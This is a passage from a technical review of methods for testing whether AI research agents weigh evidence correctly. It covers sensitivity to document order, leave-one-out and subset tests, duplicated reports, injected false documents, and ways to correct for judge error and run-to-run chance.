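An average near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is wide for a sample of 768, which implies that the effect had a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 decibans across hypotheses, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 70%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5 gives about 1.3 decibans. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates did not clearly favor evidence in any position, but they seem to have varied more than Claude Opus 5's on individual hypotheses. Some of this variation is chance, and a few extreme answers could account for much of it.

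In the Ibis0 model without written reasoning, the key result had about as much influence in last place as in first place, and less in between. A comparison of only first and last place would have missed this effect, so Igoe and colleagues compared first place with the average of the three later places.

When Qwen3 and Ibis0 wrote out their reasoning before answering, each model's preference shifted away from first place by about half a deciban. This nearly removed Qwen3's preference for first place and turned Ibis0's small preference for first place into a small preference for later places.

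### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment counted as a change. Paruchuri and colleagues counted any difference in the text of a short answer across six orders. Cao and colleagues counted only changes between right and wrong across three orders, so a switch from one wrong answer to another did not affect their score. Both used questions from HotpotQA, so subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4o's score of over 90% means that correctness changed in at most about a tenth of cases, close to the 13% flip rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro on evidence passages.

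The number of documents does not seem to be the main cause either. Cao and colleagues used up to 100 passages and found more stability than Paruchuri and colleagues did with three to six. The models and the scoring also differed, so this comparison does not rule out that order matters more in longer lists.

Missing evidence probably accounts for some of the flips. Paruchuri and colleagues kept questions whose passages might not contain the answer, because real searches also return incomplete evidence. When Banerjee and colleagues searched the MultiHop-RAG articles and kept the ten best passages, these included at least one required fact for 82% of questions but every required fact for only 19%. A model without the necessary facts has to guess or rely on memory, and its guess may depend on which passage it read last. A tester could check whether missing evidence contributes to flips by reporting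 separate flip rates for questions with complete and incomplete evidence.

Igoe and colleagues also tested newer GPT and Claude models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) than FACET-PROBE did. The small average effects they found could reflect improvement in the models, but their task also made it easier to give stable answers, because nine of the ten items were neutral and none contradicted the key result. None of these experiments ran both generations of models on the same questions with the same scoring, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from better models.

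For agents that synthesise evidence, the most important factor may be how evenly the evidence is balanced. The null results come mainly from tasks with one clear answer, such as a lookup, a school mathematics problem or a request that fits only one tool. A small shift in a model's estimate cannot change such an answer. In the six-study example, the total of +1.2 equals about 5.2 decibans in favour of the treatment. If reordering caused random, normally distributed shifts in an agent's estimate, with a standard deviation of 3.7 decibans, it would reverse the verdict about 8% of the time. If the evidence favoured the treatment by only 1 deciban, the same shifts would reverse it about 39% of the time. An agent can therefore look stable on questions with clear answers but be unreliable when good studies conflict.

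## Removing and adding evidence

An agent's conclusion should stay the same in a fair order test, but it should change when the tester adds or removes evidence. The size of the change should be proportional to the strength of that evidence, so some additions and removals should reverse the conclusion and others should barely affect it.

The six studies' scores add up to +1.2, which makes the probability that the treatment works 0.77. In a leave-one-out test, the tester reruns the synthesis once for each study, with that study removed. The correct total for each rerun is +1.2 minus the removed study's score.

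| Study removed | New total | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| B | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| C | +0.7 | 0.67 |
| D | +1.6 | 0.83 |
| E | +2.1 | 0.89 |
| F | +1.5 | 0.82 |

An agent that weighs the studies correctly reverses its verdict in exactly one of these runs, the one without study A. An agent that never reverses its verdict is making a mistake. This question would count toward even a perfect agent's flip rate, so a tester can't treat the flip rate as an error rate when the evidence changes.

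### How far the conclusion should move

Scoring such a test requires a reference aggregator, an explicit rule that gives the correct conclusion for any set of evidence. For the six studies, the rule is to add the scores to the prior log odds. In medicine, the rule is usually a meta-analysis, which averages the effects measured in several trials. The simplest kind weights each trial by one divided by the variance of its estimate, so a trial with half the standard error of another counts four times as much.

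DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, write the rule as a weighted average:

G(Z) = (α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ) / n

Here z₁ to zₙ are the values of the relevant property in each document, such as how positive a film review is, and the α's are the weights. A summary of the documents should express roughly the value G(Z).

An agent is undersensitive if its conclusion moves less than the reference aggregator's, and oversensitive if it moves more. Suppose two agents both give the correct 0.77 for the full pool. When a study is removed, the first agent's conclusion moves a quarter as far as it should in log odds, and the second's moves twice as far as it should.

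| Study removed | Correct probability | Undersensitive agent | Oversensitive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| E | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The undersensitive agent never reverses its verdict, and the oversensitive one reverses it twice. Counting reversals isn't enough, because an agent that reversed its verdict only when study F was missing would have the right number of reversals but the wrong verdict in two of the six runs. A better test is to plot the agent's change in log odds against the correct change for each run and fit a line. The slope should be 1, but it is 0.25 for the undersensitive agent and 2 for the oversensitive one. Points scattered far from the line mean the agent responds inconsistently.

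The reference aggregator also has to specify what the agent may believe without the evidence, which in the example is a probability of 0.5. With a real drug, the model may have read about study A in training, and it could still use that knowledge after the study is deleted from its context. The tester can tell the agent to use only the documents supplied, or avoid the problem by using fictional subjects, as Xiao and Yu do.

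Real studies rarely have agreed scores. A tester who knows only which side each study supports can still run a weaker check by removing a study that supports the treatment. The agent should not become more confident that the treatment works.

### Ways of changing the evidence

The main designs differ in what they change and in how large the correct response is.

| Design | Example | Correct probability (0.77 before the change) |
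|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | Remove study E | 0.89 |
| Random subset | Keep only B, D and F | 0.50 |
| Removal by stance | Remove all studies against the treatment | 0.94 |
| Removal of decisive evidence | Remove A and B | 0.25 |
| Duplicate or paraphrase | Add a press report that repeats study E | 0.77 |
| Added conflicting claim | Add an article that denies the benefit but has no data | About 0.77 |

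Random subsets show how much a conclusion depends on which studies were available. There are 20 ways to keep three of the six studies. For 13 of these subsets, the correct verdict is that the treatment works, for 6 it is that the treatment doesn't work, and one is an exact tie. So even a perfect agent would often reach a different verdict on a subset than on the full pool. Subsets picked by an agent's search are not random, which raises further problems.

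Removing documents according to the side they support shifts the balance of evidence step by step in a known direction, which makes it easy to see when an agent is undersensitive to the change. Removing decisive evidence is a sharper test because it changes the correct verdict. Both designs require the tester to first judge what each document supports, and an error in that judgement can look like an error by the agent.

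The leave-one-out test can miss evidence that strongly affects the conclusion. Suppose two articles in the pool both report study A. Removing either one leaves the other, so the conclusion should stay the same and neither article appears to have any influence. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.40. A tester should therefore also group documents with the same content and remove each group together.

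A leave-one-out test can also check a model's account of what influenced it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most. The model's choice matched the result of actually removing each document on only 26% of 200 questions, while guessing would have matched about 11% of the time, with about nine documents per question. Asking a model which evidence mattered is therefore a poor substitute for removing the evidence. The result may understate the model's self-knowledge, though, because the documents hardly moved its average probability, and several may have been nearly tied for the most influential.

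### Finding the evidence that matters most

Statisticians commonly test whether a meta-analysis depends on any single trial by recomputing it without each trial in turn. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) extends this check from single items to small groups of data points. It defines the most influential set as the group, up to a chosen share of the data, whose removal changes the result most.

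Removing less than 1% of the data could reverse several published results in economics. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Other results survived the removal of 5% or 10% of the data.

Trying every group is rarely feasible. There are more than a billion ways to remove 4 data points from 400, and at one second per analysis they would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

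1. Give every data point a weight of 1.
2. Calculate how fast the result would change if the weight of each point changed slightly.
3. Rank the points by this rate and select those whose removal should move the result furthest in the chosen direction.
4. Remove the selected points together and run the analysis once more.

The last step guards against errors in the approximation. If the conclusion reverses, the data certainly contain a small group of observations that can reverse it, but if it doesn't, another group might still do so. More recent methods in *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) can handle millions of observations.

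A tester can adapt this procedure to an agent. Documents don't have adjustable weights, but the tester can rank them with a leave-one-out test, then remove the top few together in one more run. With 20 documents, this takes 22 runs, including one on the full pool, while removing every group of three in turn would take 1,140. Each run would need repeating because agents also vary by chance.

Removing evidence can reverse the conclusion of a sound analysis. Broderick and colleagues show that this can happen even in a large sample with a correct statistical model, if the effect is small relative to the noise in the data. DeYoung and colleagues made use of this sensitivity in close results by choosing removals that change what a meta-analysis finds, as described below. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) warns that a change of sign alone is a poor guide, since it can flag stable effects and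 miss excessive influence. The paper instead tests whether the largest influence in a dataset exceeds what ordinary sampling variation would produce. An agent's conclusion is compared with the reference aggregator's. If removing A reverses both, the agent has behaved correctly and the fragility lies in the evidence.

### The first paired tests of order and composition

DeYoung and colleagues ran the original version of the two tests together, on summaries of film reviews and of clinical trials. The film data covered 9,095 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with about 27 reviews each. The website's staff write a short consensus for each film, and the share of positive reviews served as the reference. The medical data covered 16,500 trials from about 2,600 Cochrane reviews, with each review's meta-analysis as the reference.

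They tested small models trained for summarization, several systems designed to combine opinions, and GPT-4. To score the summaries, they used one program that estimates how positive a text is and another, RobotReviewer, that detects whether a text reports a statistically significant effect. RobotReviewer is not very reliable, since it agreed with the meta-analysis on only 68.6% of the expert-written summaries.

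For the order test, the researchers shuffled each set of documents 100 times and generated a summary for each order. To save money, they used ten orders and 100 sets of documents for GPT-4. With film reviews, they measured how far the sentiment of each summary was from the average for that film. With trials, they recorded how often the summaries of one set reported a significant effect. If order made no difference, either all of the summaries of a set would report one or none would.

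Most models were oversensitive to order. When it changed, the sentiment varied widely and the medical conclusion often switched. GPT-4's medical conclusions varied less than most other models' did. One system, QT, ignores order by design, so its results did not vary.

In the composition test on films, the researchers took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, while keeping all the negative ones. They then did the same with the negative reviews. The models' summaries were undersensitive to these changes. When the researchers plotted the summaries' sentiment against the reviews' sentiment, human-written summaries had a slope of about 1, and the models' summaries generally had a lower slope. The models tended to switch between clearly positive and clearly negative summaries, and did so only after a large change in the reviews.

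The correlations are more mixed. They are measured by R², the share of the variation in the summaries' sentiment that the reference accounts for.

| System | R² with all reviews | R² after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| QT | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| REFLECT (standard training) | 0.43 | 0.44 |

R² fell for only 8 of the 15 systems, and GPT-4's fell by far the most, though DeYoung and colleagues describe a substantial drop. R² also can't detect undersensitivity by itself, because an agent that always moved exactly a tenth as far as it should would score a perfect 1.

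GPT-4's score may have fallen because the instructions named the film, so the model could draw on what it already knew about the film's reception. Removing the bad reviews of a famous flop would not remove the model's knowledge that the film flopped. The researchers also raise memorization as a possible explanation. If that is right, GPT-4 still failed to summarise the reviews it was given, but its high score on the full set may also have come partly from memory.

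For the medical test, the researchers selected 139 reviews with conflicting trials. They ranked the trials by their weighted effects and removed those needed to change the meta-analysis result from significant to not significant, or the reverse. GPT-4 agreed with the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% on the original reviews. Its summaries sometimes became less certain but overall did not reflect the changed finding.

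The test's criterion, statistical significance, is blunt. Suppose three trials each measure an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. Together they are significant, because their average is 2.6 standard errors from zero. One trial alone is not significant, because it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, although the estimated effect is still 0.3. A summary that still describes a probable benefit after two trials are removed could be reasonable, but it would fail the test. This problem and RobotReviewer's unreliability as a judge make the medical result weaker evidence of undersensitivity than the film result.

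Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, had reached a different conclusion about order after adding, deleting, replacing, duplicating and reordering the documents given to summarization models. Reordering had no significant effect on four of the five datasets, and duplicates made little difference as long as they did not replace relevant documents. But they scored each summary by how closely its wording matched a human-written summary. Adding the word "not" can reverse a conclusion and barely change this score, so the models' conclusions could still have depended on order.

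### Removing the evidence a model cites

In fact-checking, a model judges whether a set of sentences supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information, and cites the sentences it relied on. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) delete the cited sentences and ask the model again. They repeat this for four rounds, each time deleting the sentences the model has just cited. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer that there is too little information.

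Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that remains after round r:

gᵣ = accuracy after round r / accuracy before any deletion

The share of answers that match the original label should fall to zero when no supporting evidence is left. The main dataset, FEVER, contains claims about subjects in Wikipedia. SciFact contains scientific claims and abstracts of research papers.

| Model | FEVER: accuracy before deletion | FEVER: share left after one round | FEVER: share left after four rounds | SciFact: share left after four rounds |
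|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after standard fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% | 85% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to knowledge from training. This is plausible for FEVER, which includes claims a model can classify without a document, such as that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning kept much smaller shares on SciFact than on FEVER, which also supports this explanation, although Gemini's share was about 2% on both datasets.

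The share left after one round overstates the problem, though. GPT-4o-mini cited only 70% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, so the first deletion often left good evidence behind. The annotators had also looked for enough evidence to support a verdict, not for every relevant sentence. A model that kept its verdict because another sentence supported it was behaving correctly. Later rounds are more informative because they remove this other evidence too.

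Fine-tuning on claims and their evidence made Llama more accurate, but its answers hardly changed after the deletions. Its training examples always contained enough evidence, so it never had to learn to answer that there was too little. When the researchers added training examples with the evidence removed, the share left on FEVER fell to 1% after one round and the original accuracy stayed at 96%. The earlier insensitivity therefore came partly from the training examples, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed it.

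### Repeating the same evidence

A second report of the same finding should not change the conclusion unless its author checked the finding independently. If an agent treated two press articles about study E as two new studies, it would subtract another 1.8 from the total, put the probability that the treatment works at 0.35, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, turn this into an exact test. In their artificial problems, each report either contains a new observation or passes on an earlier one, and the text makes clear which. The correct probability depends only on the set of distinct observations. They build four versions of each problem:

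| | No new observation | One new observation |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated reports | Starting point | Should move by the value of the observation |
| Repeated reports added | Should equal the starting point | Should move by the same amount |

The bottom row is needed because a model that ignored all additions would pass a test that only repeated reports. In a stricter comparison, two reports have the same author and the same result, but one is a copy and the other is a new measurement. The researchers compared the difference between a model's responses to the two reports with the correct difference. A slope of 1 would mean that the model distinguished them perfectly. Two small models, trained on the correct probabilities for individual problems, had slopes of only 0.03 and 0.07, so they treated copies and new measurements almost alike. After eight rounds of repetition, their log odds had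 moved by about 1 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 73%.

Paraphrases may even be more persuasive than independent sources. Naphade collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. These were either different documents or rewordings of a single one.

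| Model | Changed answer with different documents | Changed answer with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 74% |

When there were only one or two documents, different documents had more effect on Llama than paraphrases did, but paraphrases had more effect as the number grew. The models changed their answers less often when the context already contained one document on each side. In that case, different documents had more effect on Llama than paraphrases did, but some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

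The finding that these models overcount repetition is fairly secure, since a paraphrase adds no evidence. It is less clear that they prefer repetition to independent support. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, so different documents may often have run out, while a language model could produce as many paraphrases as needed. Most of the web documents were also weak, and the argument in a rewritten paragraph may have been clearer than in a scraped one.

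### Adding one false document

*DRNoise* (2026) provides a dramatic recent example of oversensitivity. It contains 100 research tasks with a closed collection of documents. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificate and delivery records. Two separate chains of records lead to the same supplier. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking article that names the wrong supplier. All the truthful records stay in the collection and contradict the article.

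| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Share of solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

Adding the false document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it. Qwen3-32B lost less only because it had solved few tasks without the document. In MiroFlow, a different agent program, GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell sharply, from 70% to 22%.

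The agents had some reason to take the article seriously, because outside an experiment a trade publication that directly answers a question is often right. An agent that has seen only some of the records may also be unable to refute it. In further tests, GPT-5.4 ran an average of 4.5 searches when the false document was present, down from 7.1 without it, and found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It had found a complete chain in only 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched to the false answer.

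To test how well GPT-5.4 weighs evidence when it doesn't have to search for it, the researchers gave it all the relevant records at once. It answered every task correctly without the false article and 91 of 100 with it. The model could usually reject the false claim when it had the evidence, so most of the errors the article caused came from an incomplete search. But in a few logs, the agent gave the false answer even after receiving records that refuted it.

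Part of the effect also arises because the false answer is stated directly, while the true one must be inferred from records. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the correct answer, accuracy with the false article rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Changing the source of the false claim mattered less. On tasks it had previously solved, GPT-5.4 adopted the claim 84% of the time when it came from a trade review, 83% when it came from an audit report, and still 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. A reference aggregator would give a forum post very little weight against two chains of business records.

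### Adding more search results

Ordinary search results are much less adversarial than this. In their study of Wikipedia passages, Cao and colleagues also compared models' answers across sets of different sizes. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so the comparison tested the effect of adding evidence. For each question, a model scored 1 at a given size if its answer was at least as good as at every smaller size, and 0 if it had lost a correct answer. Every model averaged above 80%, as it had in the test of order.

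For most models, overall accuracy rose with more passages, but the models lost some correct answers while gaining others. Cao and colleagues calculated that accuracy would rise much more steeply if a model could always keep its best answer from any of the smaller sets of passages. They found the same trade-off when they compared answers with and without any passages. When Mistral Large received search results, it lost correct answers on about 14% of questions and its overall accuracy fell.

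The score has two limitations as a test of evidence use. A model that answers a question wrongly at every size gets full marks, because it never loses a correct answer. The score also counts every lost correct answer as an error. This is mostly fair for factual questions, where the extra passages are more likely to be irrelevant than to support a different answer. On a contested question, new evidence can be misleading, and an agent that weighs it properly will sometimes abandon a true conclusion. Suppose the treatment in the six-study example works, but a seventh study scores −1.5 by chance. The correct total is then −0.3 and the correct probability is 0.43, so the agent should change its verdict even though the new verdict is false.

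## Deciding whether the conclusion really changed

Comparing conclusions is easy when an agent answers with a single probability, as in the six-study example. But research agents usually write several pages, and two runs on identical evidence rarely produce the same text. The tester first has to reduce each report to something comparable, then measure how often that result changes when the input stays the same.

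### Reducing a report to a conclusion

The simplest way to record a conclusion is with a verdict label, such as "works", "does not work" or "undecided". Xiao and Yu use a second language model, called a judge, to assign labels. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's complete final message, and classifies the message as choosing the correct answer, choosing a wrong one or making no choice. A hedged preference counts as a choice, because otherwise slightly more cautious wording in one run could count as a change of conclusion.

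The "no choice" label can reveal changes that a count of wrong answers misses. In one of Xiao and Yu's tests, the model GLM-5 received all the evidence at once. One version put a document supporting the wrong answer first, and the other put a document supporting the right answer first. GLM-5 never chose the wrong answer in either version, but it made no choice on 140 of 200 questions in one and 127 in the other. Its conclusion therefore changed on at least 13 questions, though some of these changes may be due to chance.

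A signed score also records how strongly the agent supports its verdict. Xiao and colleagues use a scale from −1 to +1, where the sign shows which side the evidence favours. A probability p becomes 2p − 1 on this scale, so 0.77 becomes +0.54. It is best to record both the verdict and the score, because a score can fall from +0.8 to +0.2 without changing the verdict, while a shift from +0.04 to −0.04 reverses it. Xiao and colleagues calculate their score from the documents the agent opened. This avoids misreading the agent's report, but it doesn't show whether the agent weighed those documents correctly.

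For reports with several findings, a tester can compare sets of claims using a measure such as the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct items that two sets share. Ren and colleagues use it to compare sets of retrieved documents. Suppose one report claims that a treatment lowers blood pressure, is safe and helps older patients most, while another claims that it lowers blood pressure, is safe and is expensive. They share two of four distinct claims, so the distance is 0.5. This measure gives every claim equal weight, so the tester still needs to compare the main conclusions separately.

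### How often the judge is wrong

Comparing wording instead of meaning exaggerates instability. In their FACET-PROBE audit, Paruchuri and colleagues gave models mixtures of text and images in six different orders and asked for free-form answers. The wording differed across the orders on 81% to 99% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. When a judge then decided whether all six answers were equivalent in meaning, the apparent flip rate fell by 10 to 90 percentage points.

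Language model judges also label hedged answers more accurately than simple rules do. Xiao and Yu wrote 330 test answers with known labels. A program that looked for the candidates' names labelled only 63.3% correctly, partly because it could not return "no choice". All seven language models they tested scored at least 96.7%, and six made no mistakes. Real reports are probably harder to judge than these answers, which followed 11 set patterns.

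An audit of the same experiment found that the judge had received only the first 2,000 characters of some answers. When the researchers regraded the 342 affected answers in the main dataset using their full text, 35 grades changed. This error could be much more common with long reports, which often state their conclusion at the end.

Even a small error rate can create many false flips. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of reports at random. If an agent reaches the same conclusion in all six runs, the chance that the judge mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A tester can measure such random errors by running the judge several times on the same reports. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use visual tools, did this with fixed agent logs. Although the logs were the same each time, the measured success rates of two models had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage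 points. Complete reruns of the agents gave similar figures, 1.21 and 0.70 points.

Repeating the judge doesn't reveal an error that it makes every time. For this, Paruchuri and colleagues compared judges from different companies, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.81 for answers written by ChatGPT models, 0.73 for Gemini and 0.59 for Claude. The lower figure for Claude does not necessarily mean the judges disagreed more often, because kappa also depends on how often they find a difference. If two judges each find a difference in half of the cases and agree on 92% of cases, kappa is 0.84. If they each find a difference in only 10% of cases, the same 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56, because two judges who usually answer "equivalent" would often agree by chance.

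The audit also included 181 questions with short known answers, so the researchers could check correctness without a judge. The judge's flip rate was 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher than the rate at which answers changed between right and wrong. Part of this gap is legitimate, since a switch between two wrong answers is a real change of conclusion. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear how much of the rest is judge error.

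### Separating order from chance

Identical runs of an agent can reach different conclusions fairly often. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated financial data and gave a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs on the same dataset reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

Developers can make a model's choice of words less random by lowering a setting called temperature, but results can vary even at zero, where the model should always pick the most probable next piece of text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analysed 60,000 agent runs, found this variation. In one case, success rates varied more at zero (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%). Some providers don't offer the setting, and the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models in FACET-PROBE rejected it.

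The remedy is a same-order control, in which the tester runs the agent repeatedly on identical input. The excess flip rate is then

excess flip rate = flip rate with shuffled input − flip rate with identical input

using the same number of runs in both conditions. Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control with six runs per question on two Gemini models at temperature zero. Two of their datasets contained medical questions.

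| Material | Model | Identical input | Shuffled input | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Evidence passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Sets of images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Sets of images | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

For evidence passages, the flip rate on identical input was more than half the rate on shuffled input. Without the identical-input control, a tester would have attributed far too many flips to order. The difference between the two rates is also uncertain. Its 95% intervals are roughly 9 ± 8 percentage points for Pro and 6 ± 9 for Flash, assuming that each rate comes from all 150 questions in the dataset and that the two rates are independent.

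Each model needs its own baseline. In a separate check with three identical runs per question, the share of questions with any disagreement ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Live searches and fixed sets of documents also need separate baselines. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents find and organize research papers, reran every model three times. Results varied little when the papers were supplied and more when the agents had to search for them.

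### Why subtraction cannot explain individual flips

Suppose that out of 100 medical questions, 11 flip on identical input and 20 flip when the passages are shuffled. The difference of 9 is not the number of flips caused by order, because the 11 questions need not be among the 20. Chance and order can also both affect the same question, and the flip rate counts that question only once.

This overlap makes order effects look smaller when chance variation is high. Suppose order alone would flip 10% of questions and chance alone would flip 11%, independently of each other. Together they flip 1 − 0.90 × 0.89, or about 20%, so the excess over chance is 9 percentage points. If chance alone flipped 60%, the total would be 64% and the excess only 4 points, even though order alone would still flip 10%.

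Something similar may have happened when Paruchuri and colleagues raised the temperature of the Gemini models. The excess for the order of multiple-choice options fell from 4.9 to 2.2 percentage points for Flash and from 5.2 to 1.7 for Pro. A measure of how much accuracy differs between orders, corrected for chance variation, fell much less proportionally, from 17.3 to 14.1 points for Flash and from 13.4 to 10.2 for Pro.

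Another weakness of their control is that it repeats only one order. If the agent happens to be unusually consistent in that order, the baseline is too low for the others. Ren and colleagues avoid this by running each of eight orders twice. For every pair of orders, they calculate

excess disagreement = average disagreement between runs with different orders − average disagreement between runs with the same order

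Their results for DeepSeek V4 on 200 questions show why the control is needed. The agent decided whether to search after receiving two of six documents in one version, and after receiving all six in the other. Answers from different orders disagreed almost equally often in both versions, 26.6% and 26.5% of the time. But runs with the same order disagreed 14.4% of the time in the first version and 25.2% in the second. Order therefore added about 12 percentage points of disagreement when the agent decided early, but only 1.3 points, which could be chance, when it waited.

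Ren and colleagues put a different marker in the prompt for each repeat and used the same two markers in every order. Two runs of the same order therefore always have different markers, but runs of different orders can share one. The researchers compared only runs with different markers, because including pairs that share a marker could bias the result. Suppose that on identical evidence, runs with the same marker disagree 10% of the time and runs with different markers disagree 14% of the time. If half of the comparisons between orders used runs with the same marker, their average disagreement would be 12%, and changing the order would appear to reduce disagreement by 2 percentage points even though it had no effect.

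Excess disagreement can also make a large shift look small. Suppose an agent concludes that the treatment works in 90% of runs when study A comes first and in 60% when study E comes first. Runs with different orders disagree 42% of the time. Runs with the same order disagree 18% of the time with A first and 48% with E first, or 33% on average. The excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. The same relationship holds for any yes-or-no verdict, so an excess of 1 point can mean a 10-point difference in how often the agent reaches a verdict. Reporting how often each order leads to each verdict is therefore worthwhile.

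To find out whether order changed the conclusion on a particular question, the tester needs to run each order several times. If five runs with A first all favour the treatment and five with E first all reject it, order is a likely cause, because if order had no effect, ten runs with five verdicts of each kind would divide perfectly by order only 2 times in 252. Among 150 questions, though, one such split could still occur by chance.

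### How the number of runs changes the result

Chance alone also makes the flip rate rise with the number of runs, even if order has no effect. Suppose an agent has a usual answer to every question and gives one particular other answer in 5% of runs. Over n runs, the probability of at least one disagreement is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − 0.05ⁿ

| Number of runs | Questions with any disagreement | Average disagreement between two runs |
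|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |

If a tester compared six shuffled runs with only two identical ones, this agent would appear to have an order effect of about 17 percentage points. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in the financial data experiment, where two runs of Opus disagreed 12% of the time, but at least one of three runs differed on 17.5% of the datasets.

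*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses the average agreement over all pairs of runs. The expected value of this average does not depend on the number of runs, as the last column of the table illustrates. The paper also tests whether an agent is perfectly consistent, but a single real disagreement is enough to show that it isn't. Its second test is more useful here because it compares repeated runs on the original input with runs on altered input.

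The flip rate is still useful because it shows how many questions are affected. A majority vote over repeated runs can help separate occasional slips from stable differences between orders. If each order's answer is the majority of three runs, a 5% chance of departing from the usual answer falls to 0.7%, and the flip rate over six orders falls from 26% to about 4%. When Paruchuri and colleagues used such votes with the six closed models, the flip rates changed by at most 4 percentage points, so occasional slips probably did not cause most of the flips. Questions on which a model is close to evenly split could still have flipped by chance, because a majority vote does little to stabilise them.

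### Converting the Bloomberg score into flips

The Bloomberg score of Cao and colleagues, 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the correctness marks over three orders, has only two possible values for each question and number of passages. If all three marks agree, the standard deviation is 0 and the score is 1. If one differs, the standard deviation is √(1/3 × 2/3), or 0.471, and the score is 0.057. The share of cases in which correctness changes is therefore

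share that changes = (1 − average score) / 0.943

An average score of 0.90 means correctness changed in about 11% of cases. The calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by three rather than two. This matches the paper's statement that the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5.

Converting the result from three orders to six requires an assumption about how the changes are distributed across questions. If every question is equally unstable, a flip rate of 11% over three random orders becomes about 20% over six. If some questions are perfectly stable and each of the rest is equally likely to be answered right or wrong, it becomes about 14%. So even a score of 0.90 is compatible with a six-order flip rate of 14% to 20%, before counting switches between two wrong answers.

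Some of these changes may come from errors by the judge. Cao and colleagues used a Llama model to mark the answers, and its marks matched GPT-4o's on 93% of a sample of 2,000. If the Llama judge was wrong in half of the disagreements, or 3.5% of answers, and its errors were independent, it would create a false change in about 10% of cases over three orders, which is nearly all of the 11%. The judge's errors probably account for less than that, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers.

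### A protocol for the test

The following design suits a test with a fixed set of documents.

1. Before the first run, fix the possible verdicts, the judge's instructions and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Run every question in several orders, with at least two runs per order. Mix the orders over time, so that an unannounced model update doesn't affect only one of them.
3. Use a judge from a different company than the agent's, don't tell it which order produced each report, and have people check a sample of its verdicts.
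4. Calculate the excess disagreement and the share of each verdict in each order.
5. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions.
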